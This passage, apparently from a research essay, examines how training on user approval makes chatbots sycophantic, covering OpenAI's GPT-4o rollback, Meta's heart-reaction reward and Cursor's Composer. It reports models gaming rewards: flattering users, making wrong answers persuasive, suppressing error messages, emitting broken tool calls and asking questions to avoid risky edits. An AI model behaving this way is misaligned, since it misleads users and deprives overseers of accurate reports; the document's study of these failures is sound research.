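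Attempts of this kind do not always work. When *One Bias After Another* removed the agreement signal from reward models' internal representations, one model's rate of giving way fell from 36.5% to 16.0% on one test, while another's rose from 75.6% to 88.7% on a set of maths problems. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting one bias can shift the optimisation pressure to another. A model that can no longer earn reward by agreeing might write longer or more confident answers instead.

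### When the reward model misreads the raters

In the cases so far, the reward has reflected what raters or users wanted, including their biases. A reward model can also predict their preferences wrongly, and for a long time this was the better-studied problem. The classic experiment is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which the researchers trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its outputs.

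The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

d(a − b d) for best-of-N and d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b depend on the proxy. By the best-of-N formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers fitted it with N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher peaks, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. The KL penalty worked only like stopping early: at any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with it or without it.

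Later work found the same pattern in other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model, and correcting for length didn't cure the problem. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable improvement grows roughly as

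√min(log M, K).

Similarly, the tallest person in a crowd is only slightly taller when the crowd is ten times as large. Aouad and colleagues confirmed the dependence on M, the number of comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. That 500-fold increase raises √log M by only 40%. A developer who wants to optimise harder without over-optimising therefore needs exponentially more data as the KL divergence grows.

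More data reduces only the proxy's errors in predicting the gold model's scores, though. All these experiments treat the gold model, or a judge standing in for it, as correct by definition. Gao and colleagues noted that labels may also differ from what people really want, for example when a labeller picks an answer that only appears to do the job, and that their set-up leaves this out. If the gold model's scoring favoured agreement, its score could keep rising as the assistant became more sycophantic, and extra comparisons would make the proxy reproduce that preference more accurately. A company with millions of thumbs-up ratings can use them to reduce noise in its reward model, but not to remove a bias that its users share.

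### How much of today's sycophancy this explains

The theorems apply when the reward favours agreement, the reward model has unlimited data, and training finds the exact optimum. Real training is approximate, and a model can become sycophantic in other ways.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured three kinds of sycophancy after each training stage of three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Training on preferences increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the sycophancy was already present after the models had learned to imitate written answers. In OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose most, by 11.7 points, in a later stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers and involved no human approval. Yang and colleagues add that much of the text these models imitated came from other companies'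 assistants, which had themselves been trained on preferences. Some of the sycophancy may therefore have come indirectly from preference training.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect from preference training in another study of OLMo 3, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They asked the model 1,000 questions that it could answer correctly, then objected to its answers. It gave up its correct answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. Yang and colleagues' closest measure, which used longer and more elaborate rebuttals on maths and medical questions, rose only from 60.5% to 63.8%, so the size of the effect evidently depends a great deal on the test.

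Blank and colleagues also looked for the bias that Shapira and colleagues' account requires, but did not find it. Preferred and rejected answers agreed with the user about equally often, and when only one endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred answer 10.6% of the time. The sycophancy seems to have come from the models that wrote the answers. In half of the main data, a large Qwen model wrote every preferred answer and a small one wrote every rejected answer, and the large one was 22.5 times as likely to give way when challenged. DPO trained OLMo 3 to resemble the large model and differ from the small one, including in ways that were not visible in any single answer. When the researchers swapped the labels, the rate fell to 0.6%.

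Neither study trained on user feedback, so they don't show what a reward that favours agreement would do. They do show that training can make a model agree more even when no bias towards agreement is found in the preference data. KTO had the same effect as DPO in Blank and colleagues' tests. Methods that pair a new model's answers with an older model's, as DRIFT does, could also have this effect.

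Confidence also protects a base model less than it might seem to, because p in the formula is the chance that the model endorses the belief after the user has expressed it. A model that was sure of its answer beforehand may not have a p close to zero. Yao and colleagues first measured how strongly models favoured their correct answers, then had the user reply "I think the answer is X", naming a wrong option. Post-trained models switched to the wrong option on 61% to 100% of the questions they had got right. OLMo 2, an earlier model in the OLMo series, switched on every question where it had been most certain. Even Qwen2.5, the most resistant model, switched on about a quarter of the questions where it had been most certain.

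## Two deployed chatbots trained on user approval

OpenAI and Meta have each reported what happened when they rewarded a widely used chatbot for pleasing its users. OpenAI's account covers GPT-4o, and journalists have since added to it and contradicted parts of it. Meta's account covers its assistant, Meta AI, and includes most of the measurements that OpenAI left out.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

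GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024, and a year later about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. During that year, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. OpenAI says its staff test many small training changes separately, then combine them in a single model. The April 2025 update included changes to make better use of user feedback, memory (which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations) and fresher data. One of these changes added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

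OpenAI was already training GPT-4o on another kind of user feedback, using a method that staff called LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Low (2025) reproduces a Wall Street Journal report on it by Sam Schechner and colleagues in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side, millions of times a day, and the company trained the model on a distillation of their choices. Before GPT-4o's release, versions trained heavily on such signals did little better than others on internal tests of science and reasoning, but far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors choose between two models' answers. One person who worked on the model said the approach gave daily use a "wow" bump. Some staff warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe.

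For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o and ran A/B tests on the few with the best intelligence and safety scores. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, that a version called HH stood out. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

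OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, which it calls a "vibe check". OpenAI says some of these testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, report that the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss this as sycophancy.

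The accounts therefore differ on whether people inside the company had identified the problem before launch. OpenAI benefits from the milder version, while the Times relied partly on anonymous employees. According to both, the company had no sycophancy test in its release process, so the testers had no measure of sycophancy to weigh against the A/B results. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI's safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.

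OpenAI launched the ChatGPT update because the users who had tried it seemed to like it. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Complaints started right away. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

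The public complaints don't necessarily contradict the A/B tests. A version can win an A/B test even if a large minority of users strongly dislike it, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries say the most vocal users hated HH. OpenAI gave neither the size of the A/B gains nor the ratings after launch in its two statements about the episode. The average user may still have preferred HH when OpenAI withdrew it.

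### Disagreement over the cause

In its longer statement, published on 2 May, OpenAI gave an early assessment that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have tipped the model into sycophancy when combined. Together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

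This is mathematically possible, though it may sound like a way of avoiding blame. Shapira and colleagues showed that agreement grows when it covaries with the exponentiated reward, and several small changes to the reward can add up. Suppose that a model endorses a user's false belief 20% of the time before reinforcement learning. The primary reward scores every correction 0.3 points above every endorsement, and each of three changes shifts that gap by 0.15 points in favour of endorsement. The results at β = 5 are as follows.

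| Changes included | Endorsement's lead in reward | Endorses the false belief |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | 5% |
| Any one | −0.15 | 11% |
| Any two | 0 | 20% |
| All three | +0.15 | 35% |

Each change on its own adds about five percentage points, so a developer who tested them separately might expect about 21% from all three together, but the actual figure would be 35%. A developer who didn't measure endorsement would see only that users liked each change.

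Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler cause. Teams examined what had gone into HH and concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI's first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was closer to this view. It says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The two statements also leave it unclear how new it was to train on the thumbs ratings. The shorter one describes them as an ordinary part of how OpenAI teaches its models, while the longer one calls the thumbs reward "additional". The software developer Simon Willison (2025) took this to be the first time the ratings had influenced the model in this way, and was surprised because OpenAI had been collecting them for a couple of years. Earlier models may have learned from the ratings in another way, such as through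 the choice of training examples.

The version that OpenAI restored is a better clue to the cause. OpenAI described its behaviour as more balanced, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, this version, called GG, dated from late March and was one of those OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meant when he complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. The company kept GG because it did not want to lose its gains in maths, science and coding. *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a later Journal article carried by To Vima, also reports that the model remained sycophantic after the rollback.

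If the thumbs reward was new in April, it can't explain the sycophancy of a model from March. LUPO might explain it, because OpenAI kept using side-by-side choices to train later updates. Some of the sycophancy could also have come from imitating written answers, as Yang and colleagues found in open models. The thumbs reward probably made an existing tendency worse, but nobody outside the company can tell by how much. OpenAI could find out by retraining HH several times, leaving out one change each time, and counting each version's sycophantic answers.

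Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT in 2025. The April update, HH, was the default for only a few days, so most of these cases presumably involved versions that OpenAI did not withdraw.

### New rules and pressure for growth

OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. The first change would have mattered most in April, because OpenAI could then have blocked HH based on the tone team's doubts.

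In its shorter statement, OpenAI also promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. Whether that helps depends on how the company measures satisfaction. HH's users came back more often, so counting return visits as long-term satisfaction would have given the company another reason to launch HH. An OpenAI spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that return visits show ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". People often do come back because it is useful, but they may also come back because it flatters them.

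Safety researchers at OpenAI had already worked with a team at MIT to follow 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes, since lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The researchers suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some colleagues thought the study too small and not rigorous, and the company did not pursue the idea for months.

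In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less agreeable. Many users found it cold and protested, so the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

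Altman went further in December. According to the Journal, he sent staff a memo asking them to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", and gave the top place on LM Arena as an example of what this should achieve. Less than eight months after the rollback, the company again wanted to make more use of the kind of data that had contributed to it. OpenAI told the Journal that it balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing, and that it had adjusted its training to keep feedback from becoming too powerful. In principle, OpenAI could make better use of these signals and still limit their influence, because a reward that is harmful at a high weight can be useful at a low one. But LM Arena visitors choose between answers much as ChatGPT's users do, so a higher ranking there would not show that the balance was right.

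OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The company said that feedback from people who liked the model's warmth had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. According to To Vima, officials said in internal meetings that they were also retiring the model because they had found it hard to contain its potential for harm. The remaining users had to pay at least $20 a month and select GPT-4o from a menu for every new chat. Their willingness to do so is much better evidence of a considered preference than a thumbs-up is. At least one of them credited the model with preventing a suicide.

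### Heart reactions as a reward

Meta's researchers set out to train on user approval and reported the drawbacks as well as the gains. Meta AI users can press and hold a message to leave a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. Only about 0.1% of the assistant's messages get one. Han and colleagues chose hearts because they were still common enough to train on, clearly positive, and associated with people continuing to use the assistant.

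To test that association, the researchers checked which new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day, controlling for factors such as how many prompts each person sent on the first day. If the share of messages with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user had stayed were 8% higher. The odds were 5% higher for thumbs-up ratings and 7% lower for thumbs-down ratings.

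A difference of ten percentage points is huge, though, when the average is 0.1%. People who like the assistant immediately may be more likely both to leave hearts and to stay, without one causing the other. Even if hearts did cause people to stay, the largest increase that Han and colleagues later achieved, from 0.1% to 0.128% of messages, would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02%. The association is a reasonable way to choose between signals, but it gives little reason to expect that training a model to get more hearts would keep users.

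The reward model was a classifier based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The researchers trained it on a million examples, each with up to ten turns of earlier conversation. They raised the share of examples with a heart from 0.1% to 10% so that the classifier had enough of them to learn from. On conversations outside the training data, it scored a message with a heart above one without about 85% of the time.

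The lack of paired answers in the logs doesn't seem to have been a serious weakness. Han and colleagues threw away one answer from each pair in a public dataset. A reward model trained on the remaining answers was only 3% less accurate at picking the answer people preferred than one trained on the full pairs.

The hearts were a bigger limitation. Users left them most often on recommendations, personal writing and emotional conversations with the AI, and often as they finished a conversation. Users also left some on factual answers they believed were correct, but the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. The researchers concluded that the reward model was probably useful only for tone and style.

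It also penalised proper refusals, as Peng and colleagues' reward model did before they corrected its labels. Meta's researchers tried filtering the data with a small safety classifier, but this barely helped, so they left those examples in and relied on a separate safety reward.

They then tested whether the reward model could predict live users' reactions. They took ten versions of the assistant that Meta had already A/B tested and averaged the reward model's scores for each version's answers to the same 10,000 prompts. The correlation between these averages and the changes in live heart reactions was 0.95. A company with such a tool can tell before a launch whether a new version is likely to please users more than the old one.

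However, none of the ten versions had been directly trained to earn hearts. They differed for other reasons, and a proxy tends to work well in that case. We can't infer from the 0.95 what happens once a model has been optimised against the score, so Han and colleagues trained two models that way.

### Three versions of Meta AI

The researchers trained three versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. All three weighted a helpfulness reward, based on annotators' choices, at 0.7 and the safety reward at 0.3. The weight on hearts was 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the "moderate" one and 0.3 in the "aggressive" one. For each prompt the model wrote four answers and trained on the best, with a KL penalty to limit drift. The researchers then gave each version at least a million prompts from real users.

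| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in live heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average score for hearts | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average score for helpfulness | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

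The 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million prompts instead of 1,000, and is very unlikely to be due to chance. The moderate version's gain is less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to nearly 19%, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user can leave many hearts. An interval that accounted for this would probably be wider and might include zero.

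Meta's reward model still predicted users' reactions when models were trained to maximise its score. The average score rose by 18% for one model and 33% for another, and the model with the larger rise also had the larger increase in hearts from live users. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, heavy optimisation exploited the reward model's errors until the true score fell. Since Meta's users did leave more hearts, whatever went wrong there had more to do with what hearts measure than with errors in the reward model.

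Most visibly, the assistant became more positive and bubbly and used more exclamation marks. Its answers stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

The aggressive version also said goodbye at the wrong time. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, because people tend to leave hearts at the end of a conversation. This is an example of causal Goodhart. The goodbye and the heart both result from a pleasant conversation ending, but saying goodbye earlier doesn't make the conversation pleasant. When one user typed gibberish several times, the assistant wished them well and said goodbye each time.

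Goodbyes can't account for much of the 28%, though. If a message with "bye" gets twice as many hearts as the average, raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by only about 2%. Most of the increase must have come from other changes, presumably the warmer tone. Removing every misplaced goodbye would therefore fix the most obvious symptom but leave most of the training's effect in place.

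Han and colleagues say they saw no reward hacking in the moderate version and that it strikes a healthy balance. It didn't repeat its goodbyes, but the share of messages with "bye" still nearly tripled. Both versions trained on hearts also ended their answers with about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one of the paper's examples, a user says their day is going badly. The baseline answer offers to listen and ends by asking what is on the user's mind. The answer that scored higher for hearts drops the question, adds that tough times are temporary, and then lists resources.

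According to the paper, helpfulness fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because Bradley–Terry scores have no meaningful zero. The moderate version scored 0.07 points below the baseline, which implies that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 52% of the time. The aggressive version scored 0.25 points below, which implies about 56%. These losses are modest, but the paper's introduction reports up to 28% more hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", and the 28% gain came from the aggressive version, whose helpfulness fell most.

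It isn't clear why helpfulness fell, since answers that scored well for hearts generally scored well for helpfulness too. Han and colleagues attribute the fall to a limit on how much training can achieve in total, so more weight on hearts leaves less room for the other goals. Alternatively, the two goals may align for ordinary answers but conflict at the extremes, where a very warm answer leaves out something useful. To separate these explanations, researchers could replace hearts with an equally weighted reward for something harmless, such as British spelling. If helpfulness fell just as much, competition between the goals would be enough to explain it.

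The study shows how a model's manner shifts towards whatever earns hearts, but it offers less evidence on sycophancy in the narrow sense, because Han and colleagues didn't count how often each version endorsed a user's false belief. A reward model that barely distinguishes true answers from false ones wouldn't discourage such endorsements, and one that rewards encouragement might promote them.

### Why users' approval did not reveal the problem

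Rewards based on approval led to opposite habits in the two chatbots: HH prolonged conversations too much, while Meta's aggressive version tried to end them too soon. The timing of users' hearts explains Meta's result. OpenAI's is harder to explain, but the company chose HH from several candidates partly because users came back to it more often. An assistant that always suggests a next step may do well on that measure. To predict what a model will learn from a positive signal, a developer also needs to know when in a conversation users tend to give it, and which users do.

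The two companies also restrained the approval signal differently. OpenAI relied on its primary reward signal and learned after the launch that other changes had weakened it. Meta kept its helpfulness and safety rewards at fixed weights and tried several weights for hearts, which was practical because a training run took one to two days on 256 processors. The researchers could therefore see the drawbacks of rewarding hearts before they settled on a weight.

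Even so, Meta's safeguard was incomplete. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness reward never scored answers to the prompts used for the hearts reward. It could reduce the misplaced goodbyes only indirectly, through what the model learned from other prompts. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also has a high helpfulness score. A goodbye would then still earn a reward at the end of a conversation but not in reply to a greeting.

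Both live tests favoured the new models because they measured much the same thing as the training had rewarded. Meta trained its model to earn heart reactions and then counted them. OpenAI added thumbs ratings as a training signal for a model already trained on side-by-side choices, then measured both in an A/B test. Such tests can confirm that training has increased approval, but not that approval still goes with good answers, because users press the same button whether an answer flatters them or serves them well.

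The warnings came from people and measures that had played no part in the new reward: testers at OpenAI who thought HH felt off, and the helpfulness score and researchers who read the answers at Meta. Han and colleagues say, however, that such reading can't keep up at scale. They recommend using the hearts score in launch decisions only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality, instruction following and safety. A company could also have experts grade a sample of answers from both arms of an A/B test without telling them which version produced each answer.

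The people who mocked HH online had in effect run the sycophancy test that OpenAI lacked. The user who asked about the soggy cereal cafe knew the idea was bad, so they could tell the praise was unearned. Most people who ask ChatGPT about a business idea hope it is good, and they can't check the answer this way.

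## How failures disappear from the signal

A friction signal counts complaints, not failures. Complaints fall when an assistant makes fewer mistakes, but also when users notice fewer of its mistakes or stop reporting them. A company that looks only at the count can't tell which of these has happened, and training that rewards a lower count can produce any of them.

### From failures to complaints

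The share of tasks that end in a complaint about a real failure is

P(failure) × P(noticed given failure) × P(complaint given noticed).

Suppose an assistant fails at 20% of its tasks, users notice half of the failures, and they complain about 40% of those they notice. The company then receives complaints about failures on 4% of tasks, in addition to complaints about correct answers, such as the calendar user's. It trains the assistant to draw fewer complaints, and the new version fails more often, but its failures are harder to spot.

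| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that fail | 20% | 30% |
| Failures that users notice | 50% | 20% |
| Noticed failures that draw a complaint | 40% | 40% |
| Tasks that end in a complaint | 4% | 2.4% |
| Tasks that end in a silent failure | 16% | 27.6% |

Complaints have fallen by 40% while failures have risen by 50%. Because users notice so few of the failures, the assistant could fail at half of all tasks before complaints returned to 4%.

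Because the three factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the complaints. A reward based on complaints is therefore the same for a model that makes half as many mistakes and one whose mistakes are half as likely to be noticed. On a hard task, making mistakes less noticeable may be much easier than making fewer of them. Users may also report fewer of the errors they notice, for example because the model apologizes charmingly.

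The company can't measure the last two factors from its complaints, because users don't report every failure. Someone has to look for the unreported failures in the transcripts, as Potts and Sudhof did with a language model. They also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the old single-message prompts. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, an improvement in the first factor. Most of the remaining failures were again invisible by their definition, but no user saw the new answers, so this is little evidence about whether users notice failures.

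People may also not complain because they don't know they can. In interviews for *Feedback by Design* (2026), inexperienced users often abandoned conversations that were going badly. One said "I didn't know it was possible" to give feedback, and another said ChatGPT had never asked for any. Training on complaints would therefore tend to fix the problems of experienced users first.

Some coding agent failures are more likely to go unrecorded than others. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* counts a problem only if the developer objects to it in the conversation. The researchers expect this to capture most cases of an agent breaking an explicit instruction, but to miss small bugs that developers fix without comment. They found that recorded problems per user message declined between February 2025 and April 2026. Agents probably did improve, but the count would also have fallen if developers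 had become less likely to notice problems or complain about them.

### Making wrong answers convincing

A model can make users less likely to notice a wrong answer by making it more persuasive. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) calls the result a "confidence trap," in which the assistant states something false with unwarranted certainty, the user accepts it, and the conversation looks like a success.

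Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that ordinary training could have this effect. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and to argue for its answers. One version used a reward model trained on people's judgements of such arguments, and the other used one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena (now LM Arena). They also trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model, rewarding it if its program passed the two simplest of a problem's tests.

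They then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge outputs from before and after training, without saying which was which. The readers had three minutes per answer and the students ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
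| Questions, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The increases of 24.1% and 18.3% in the paper's abstract are percentage points. In relative terms, people accepted 50% to 62% more of the wrong outputs. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while accuracy barely improved.

In the first row of the table, the share of wrong answers that readers did not accept fell from 59.0% to 34.9%. If users of a deployed assistant reacted the same way, and nothing else changed, complaints would fall by about 41% without the assistant getting better.

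The untrained model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to dismiss, because they were irrelevant or began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence, which included statistics, was more plausible. Its programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied on the three to five tests they wrote themselves. Wrong programs from the trained model could pass all of these tests, whereas those from the untrained model usually failed the first. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540), so laziness doesn't explain the errors they missed.

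When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, accuracy rose and the models misled people far less often. The flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, was therefore responsible.

These models were small by today's standards, and the judges were assessing tasks that weren't their own. Someone who needs the answer might check it more carefully, or not at all. The programming reward also came from an automatic test designed to imitate hurried reviewers, so only the question-answering results involve training on human judgements. The Chatbot Arena result is the most relevant to user feedback, because its voters judged answers to their own prompts.

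### Leaving errors out

The people in that experiment could see the whole answer, but users of an AI agent often see only a log or a summary, so they can miss an error that the agent leaves out.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what training does when the person giving feedback sees only part of the work. Let G be the true value of everything the assistant did, and G_obs the value a person would expect after seeing the visible part. If E⁺ is the amount by which the person overestimates the work and E⁻ the amount by which they underestimate it, then

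G_obs − G = E⁺ − E⁻.

Ordinary training on feedback maximises the average of G_obs. If the model that looks best is not actually the best, it has a higher average G_obs than the best model but a lower average G, so its average E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. Either people overestimate its work more, which the paper calls deceptive inflation, or they underestimate it less because it has spent effort on impressing them, which the paper calls overjustification. Both can happen at once. The theorem assumes that the same actions always look the same to the person, and that training finds the model with the highest average G_obs.

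In one of the paper's examples, an assistant that installs software can add a short instruction to suppress error messages. Some invented numbers illustrate how this can benefit the assistant. The installation succeeds half the time, and success is worth 6. A failure with an error message is worth −5, and a failure without one is worth −7 because it is harder to fix. When the log is silent, the user thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the assistant never tried, which is worth 0.

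If the assistant leaves the messages on, its work is worth 0.5 on average and looks that way to the user. If it suppresses them, its work is worth −0.5 on average but appears to be worth

0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0.2 × (−7) = 2.3.

Training on this user's feedback would teach the assistant to suppress the messages. A more suspicious user, who thought a hidden failure was 80% likely, would value suppressing them at only 0.2, so the assistant would do better to leave them on.

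Users can also be too suspicious. In another of the paper's examples, a successful installation produces no message, so the user doubts that it worked. Training then favours a long, detailed log that the user would rather not read.

Collecting more feedback wouldn't correct either problem, just as it wouldn't correct a bias that users share. Even a developer who knew exactly what users believed could only sometimes recover their true preferences. For example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the developer can't learn from users' ratings that they would rather it hadn't suppressed them.

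Lang and colleagues note that the gap would disappear if people knew exactly how the model behaves and reasoned perfectly about it. Real users may get partway there if they discover a few hidden failures and start to trust silent logs less and rate them lower. But users who never discover any have no reason to trust the logs less.

### Cursor's training on live use

The coding company Cursor has tested this kind of training on a large scale. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions. Each cycle begins with billions of tokens from conversations with the current version. Cursor converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it on internal benchmarks. If the new version performs no significantly worse, the company releases it. Because the cycle takes about five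 hours, most of the feedback concerns the current model.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, agent edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. The company gives no baseline rates or margins of error, and doesn't say whether the first two changes are relative or in percentage points. If they are relative, a 10% rate of dissatisfied follow-ups would have fallen to about 9.7%.

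The improvement is most likely small but real, since two different signals moved in the right direction and one of them, kept edits, is among the more reliable. But both signals can also improve if the agent avoids difficult work, which Composer learned to do in two ways during training.

#### Broken tool calls

Composer reads files and runs commands by writing tool calls, which must follow a fixed format. At first, Cursor discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer then began to write invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided negative reward.

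Cursor's training discarded examples with broken tool calls, so it never discouraged them. It did penalize failed attempts, which made similar attempts less likely and shifted probability to other outputs, including broken calls. Broken calls could therefore become more common without earning any reward. Cursor fixed this by including them as negative examples.

This adds a fourth factor to the complaint formula, the probability that a complaint reaches the training data. If users complain about 4% of tasks but the pipeline discards half of those examples, training proceeds as if the complaint rate were 2%, although users may be no less annoyed.

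Developers can create the same loophole by discarding runs that exceed a length limit. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) cites one group of researchers who found that this practice made answers to shorter problems clearer and more accurate, and another who found that it made outputs grow too quickly. Cursor saw no benefit in small tests and kept the overlong runs in its training data.

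#### Questions in place of edits

Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't lose reward over code it hadn't written. It began to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. According to Jackson and colleagues, a quirk in the reward meant that this incentive never reversed, and the share of responses with an edit would have fallen steeply if the company had not noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward.

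Avoiding risky edits can make a satisfaction signal look better. Suppose an agent makes 80 easy edits, of which users keep 90%, and 20 risky ones, of which they keep 40%. Users then keep 80 of the 100 edits. If the agent asks a question in place of half the risky edits, users keep 76 of the remaining 90, so the share kept rises from 80% to 84% even though users have less finished work. Cursor's A/B results don't include how often each version made an edit, so they don't rule this out.

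Some of those questions were probably worth asking. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, 44% of the episodes in which an agent misread the developer's intentions involved a request that was ambiguous or left out something important. An agent that never asks will often build the wrong thing. The reward has to favor asking when the request is unclear, but not just because the work is difficult.

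Cursor deliberately rewards restraint in another product, Tab, which suggests a developer's next edit as they type and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the idea with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns an average of

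0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model does best by showing only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance. The reward that Cursor actually uses is more complicated, and also takes account of the suggestion's size.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before for a given amount of typing, and almost all of the reduction was in rejected suggestions. This is a good result because a developer who is typing hasn't asked for a suggestion and loses little when none appears. But when a user asks Composer to fix a bug and it doesn't try, the bug remains.

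### Whether real users make cheating harder

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit than simulated training does, because every step between the user and the reward can contain a loophole. But they argue that the model will find it harder to get away with cheating. They say that a model that cheats on a simulated task simply gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get things done and "are less forgiving", so each attempt to game the reward in effect becomes a bug report.

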